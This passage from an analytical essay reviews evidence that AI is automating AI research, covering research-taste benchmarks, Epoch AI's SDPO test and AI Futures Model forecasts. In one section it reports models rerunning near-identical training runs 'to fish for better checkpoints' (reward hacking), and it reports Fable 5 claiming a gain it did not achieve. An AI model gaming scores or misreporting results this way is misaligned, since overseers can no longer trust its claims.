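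Even within a task, the models had weaknesses that the multiplier does not show. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and rarely dropped an idea partway through. It may have made up for this, for example by starting with better ideas.

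In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models predict the results of experiments before running them, the skill Greenblatt proposes to train. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments and earlier results from the same attempts, then predicted the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the score will not change) and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Prediction is improving steadily, but much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

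They also have some evidence on Sourbut's doubt that thinking harder can replace experiments. When they made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. Its total cost rose 53%. Thinking is still cheap compared with people, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, and one by a human expert cost $9,123.

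### Whole projects

Models look much weaker when they have to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on code and math gives a model only a score for each attempt. SDPO also uses feedback that explains why an attempt failed, such as an error message.

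GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%, which apparently came from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, despite the model's claim that it had.

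This test fixes compute and measures the gain, so it is evidence about progress per unit of compute, but it covers only one problem and sets an unusually high standard. Epoch AI chose SDPO after it was already known to be a success. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have failed to find anything as good, and the comparison leaves out any compute that Hübotter and colleagues used on ideas that failed.

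In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research projects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. R&D World reports that they had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, computing credits and open web access. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study's coauthors recorded their predictions beforehand.

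The original authors know the subject well enough to spot a weak result, but they may prefer work that resembles their own. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The study also cannot be used to calculate a multiplier, because a rejection does not measure how much progress the agents made per unit of compute.

Agents have done much better on an open-ended project with a clear score. Anthropic gave Claude agents the task of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale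 models. Anthropic does not report how much compute the human researchers used, so this comparison does not yield a multiplier either.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers ordinary work inside a laboratory. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

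These figures mostly measure experiment implementation, because someone has already decided that each task is worth doing. In an earlier report of the same name, from September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But the figures complicate Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation that AI will master implementation before taste. OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks in one important kind of coding, while Opus 5.5 already designs small experiments at least as well as experts do.

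### Why good choices may not lead to a good invention

Models do so much better on TasteVal than on Epoch AI's test partly because TasteVal does not require an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that AI systems had marked as final. Most of the more successful ones combined published techniques. Some modified a technique, but none introduced a component that was missing from the literature. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known techniques and 8% modified one. Opus 5.5 therefore beat experts at adapting known ideas within 40 hours of chip time, on tasks where adapting them was enough to do well.

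Newer models seem to go further than tuning. In TasteVal, models before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely modified techniques. The online post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares how fast models can get a small image classifier to train. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained speed mostly by shortening an existing recipe's training schedule, while Fable 5 introduced changes of its own.

Good judgment also helps only if there is a good idea to choose. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's ideas is as good as SDPO. If it considers 50 ideas, the chance that any of them is that good is about 5%, so it will usually fail to find one even if it always picks the best option. Tests that supply the options, as those of Baig and Pan do, don't measure whether a model can come up with good ideas itself. That is arguably a different skill from research taste, but an automated laboratory would need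 both.

A shortage of ideas cannot fully explain the failures on Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three matched the original result. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck.

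Whether Fable 5.1's decision shows poor taste depends on why the experiments failed. If its code was wrong, the original fault was in implementation. If the code was sound and only needed more tuning, Fable 5.1 drew the wrong conclusion from its results, which is a failure of taste. This mistake is less likely on TasteVal, where a reliable score quickly shows whether a change has helped. But a new training method may do worse than a well-tuned old one until someone gets the details right.

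Sol and Fable 5 also wasted compute in a way that better taste would not have prevented, by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This looks like reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of the result the score is supposed to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor flagged no cheating in the newest models' final submissions on TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful design of the prompts and tasks. If a laboratory relied on such agents for open-ended research, its staff would have to check the agents' claims, and it would get less from each experiment even if the agents chose their experiments well.

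## How forecasts turn improving research taste into a date and a speed

Kokotajlo thinks a taste-only singularity is possible, partly because people with very similar brains differ so much in taste that taste could probably get much better than the best human's. This argument assumes that the small differences between people's brains cause the large differences in taste. A researcher with an excellent record may also have had more compute, better colleagues or more luck, and early success tends to bring more compute and better colleagues. The argument also assumes that the trend continues past the best human, which one of Forethought's interviewees doubted.

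Even if AI's research taste has plenty of room to improve, the improvement might take a long time. It can only keep accelerating if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate both rates in its AI Futures Model, published in December 2025.

### How the model works

The model simulates AI research over time and repeats the simulation with many parameter values. It measures AI capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. As effective compute rises, AI automates more of the coding and its research taste improves.

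Coding labor and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, or how much experimentation the laboratory gets done. They combine through the constant-elasticity formula, with a median ρ of −0.155, within the range Davidson considers most likely. Both inputs have diminishing returns, so four times as many coders working in parallel count as only twice as much labor, and doubling experiment compute counts as a 1.6-fold increase. The forecasters are very unsure how large a speed-up unlimited coding labor alone could produce, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

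The model assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers. The 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Each doubling of effective compute moves AI up this same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the laboratory's overall taste is the average after these replacements.

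This average rises slowly at first. If everyone with below-median taste adopts the judgment of an AI at the median, the average goes up by only about 12%. An AI that matches the 99.9th percentile raises it about 3.4-fold.

Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, and software improves according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Here β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With constant research effort, each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. In Eth and Davidson's terms, β is 1/r. Their feedback loop depends on increasing the number of AI researchers, but this one can work by improving taste alone.

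### When better taste is enough

Suppose the laboratory gets no more chips and has already gained all it can from faster coding, so that throughput is fixed. Let taste grow as S^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Then

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − β + m)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(m − β), so each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last. If β is 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last when m is 0.8, and 13% less time when m is 1.2. A taste-only singularity occurs when m is greater than β, and it continues until software or taste approaches its limits.

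The starting speed also matters. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 6 months with m at 1.2 and about 20 months with m at 0.8. In the slower case each doubling takes longer than the last, but most people would still find the progress astonishingly fast.

With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity. In the median case, each doubling of the progress multiplier took 20% longer than the last, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time. If taste alone drives these doublings, the multiplier grows as S^m and each doubling takes 2^((β − m)/m) times as long as the last. For doublings that each take 20% longer, m is then about 0.79β. Lifland's median case was therefore below the threshold of m = β, and m would have had to be about a quarter higher to reach it.

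The median simulation took five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters also drew on judgments from outside the model, and their medians were shorter, at two years for Lifland and a year and a half for Kokotajlo. Lifland shortened his mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought laboratories might move toward research that needs less compute.

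### Kwa's doubts about the taste scale

Thomas Kwa went through the model with its developers and found that the time from automated coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI taste rises with effective compute. He had several doubts about how the model represents taste.

One concern was that the model averages taste across the staff. Kwa thought the top 0.3% of researchers probably matter much more than an average implies, because they can set the direction for everyone else. Lifland replied that the group had meant to replace the simple average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need a separate compute budget for each human and AI. He added that the model also ignores ways in which human and AI taste might complement each other.

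If Kwa is right, a laboratory's taste is already close to that of its best people, and an AI that only matched them would bring a gain of much less than 3.4-fold. The smaller gain would slow progress toward a superhuman AI researcher, but it would not change the taste-only condition, which applies once AI makes all the choices.

Kwa also had no idea whether the scale holds far above the human range. On this scale, someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas about 50 times better. Lifland answered that the model limits taste, so growth eventually falls below the exponential. For the human range, he cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation adds about as much near the top as it does on average between the median and the top. He advised treating the survey with great caution. A bigger survey would not settle Kwa's question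 either, because even among eight billion people the best would be only a little over six standard deviations above the median.

Some of Kwa's other doubts suggest that the model's forecast could be too slow. A superhuman researcher might find ways to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate many copies better than human teams can. Lifland agreed that the model should ideally apply different penalties to AI systems and humans for working in parallel. Kwa also suggested that coding and research taste may be two ends of one spectrum from small tasks to large ones. In that case, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher might arrive closer together than the model implies.

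### Revisions up to August 2026

The new model initially put the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later than *AI 2027* had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Lifland's own median for an automated coder was mid-2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

Three months later the dates began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. The reasons were all about coding: AI systems were completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he thought an automated coder must handle tasks one year long, rather than three.

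In August 2026 the forecasters began to rely mainly on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiplier minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028, close to his April estimate.

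They also revised the taste parameters after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's TasteVal. Lifland raised the rate at which AI taste rises with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3, and the ratio of top to median human taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo kept his rate at 3. Lifland's two changes together raise m by about 16%. If nothing else changed, m in his earlier median case would rise from 0.79β to about 0.92β, and each doubling of the multiplier would take only about 6% longer than the last.

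But another change to the forecasts made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately, while the new version includes the time needed to train a model with it. Brendan Halstead, a coauthor, also worried that steps might be missing from the model, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months for getting from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

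### METR's assessment and the November forecast

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

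Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). That speed-up put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

The 1.7 figure covers all AI progress, including progress from more training compute. If half of normal progress comes from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in *AI 2027*, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, researchers' labor must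 speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The forecasters used several methods, and all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

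| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
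| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the full model. It assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, and it gives two dates, one with uncertainty in the parameters and one without. The filtered model gives an earlier date because it includes further automation and usually starts from better taste. In its median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

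Filtering keeps the model's equations and discards the parameter values that fit badly, which is reasonable if the equations are sound. But few simulations had come close to 1.7, so the new date depends on parameter combinations that the forecasters had considered unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for their mistake in both the parameters and the structure of the model, but reached no strong conclusion. They do say that the research speed-up must recently have been growing by a larger factor with each point on the capabilities index.

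The speed-up is also weak evidence about taste. An AI with median taste would raise a laboratory's average by only about an eighth, so even in the filtered simulations most of the gain probably comes from faster coding. To get from there to a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters still rely on their estimates of how quickly taste improves.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate of the acceleration from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold, Bot Mutiny reports, and different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration came from AI, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3-fold, much closer to what forecasters had expected.

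Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is a guess, but METR's judgment still deserves weight because its staff saw the data and were not paid by Anthropic.

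Better training methods are one alternative explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year, that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's trend changed by about the same amount in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed at that time. Its 80% applies to the current acceleration, and there is too little public evidence to show whether the cause has changed since.

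Another possible cause is faster growth in compute for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that if Anthropic's experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

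Tadepalli (2026) argues in a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that AI's share falls below 50% if research compute rose in proportion to the help researchers got from AI. His formula makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. He has no figures for the growth in compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. Still, the distinction between labor and compute matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which research has to accelerate without more chips.

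Tadepalli also doubts informal polls in which Anthropic employees said AI made their own work 12 times as fast. He shows that even a sevenfold speed-up has odd implications. Matching it by hiring would take about 49 times as many people (seven squared), because extra workers get in each other's way, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how much the estimate depends on the wording of the question.

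### Whether the acceleration would continue

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether METR expects experiment compute to stay plentiful or expects better taste to make up for a shortage. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

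Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He thinks a doubling driven by extra labor rules out the tightest compute limits that economists have proposed, but not limits that take effect later, which he had always found more convincing. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and a laboratory could not discover those without more training compute, however well it chose its experiments.

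Lifland and colleagues go further, giving a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, while progress in other fields may depend on data that an AI laboratory cannot easily collect. The AI Futures Project had itself said that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.
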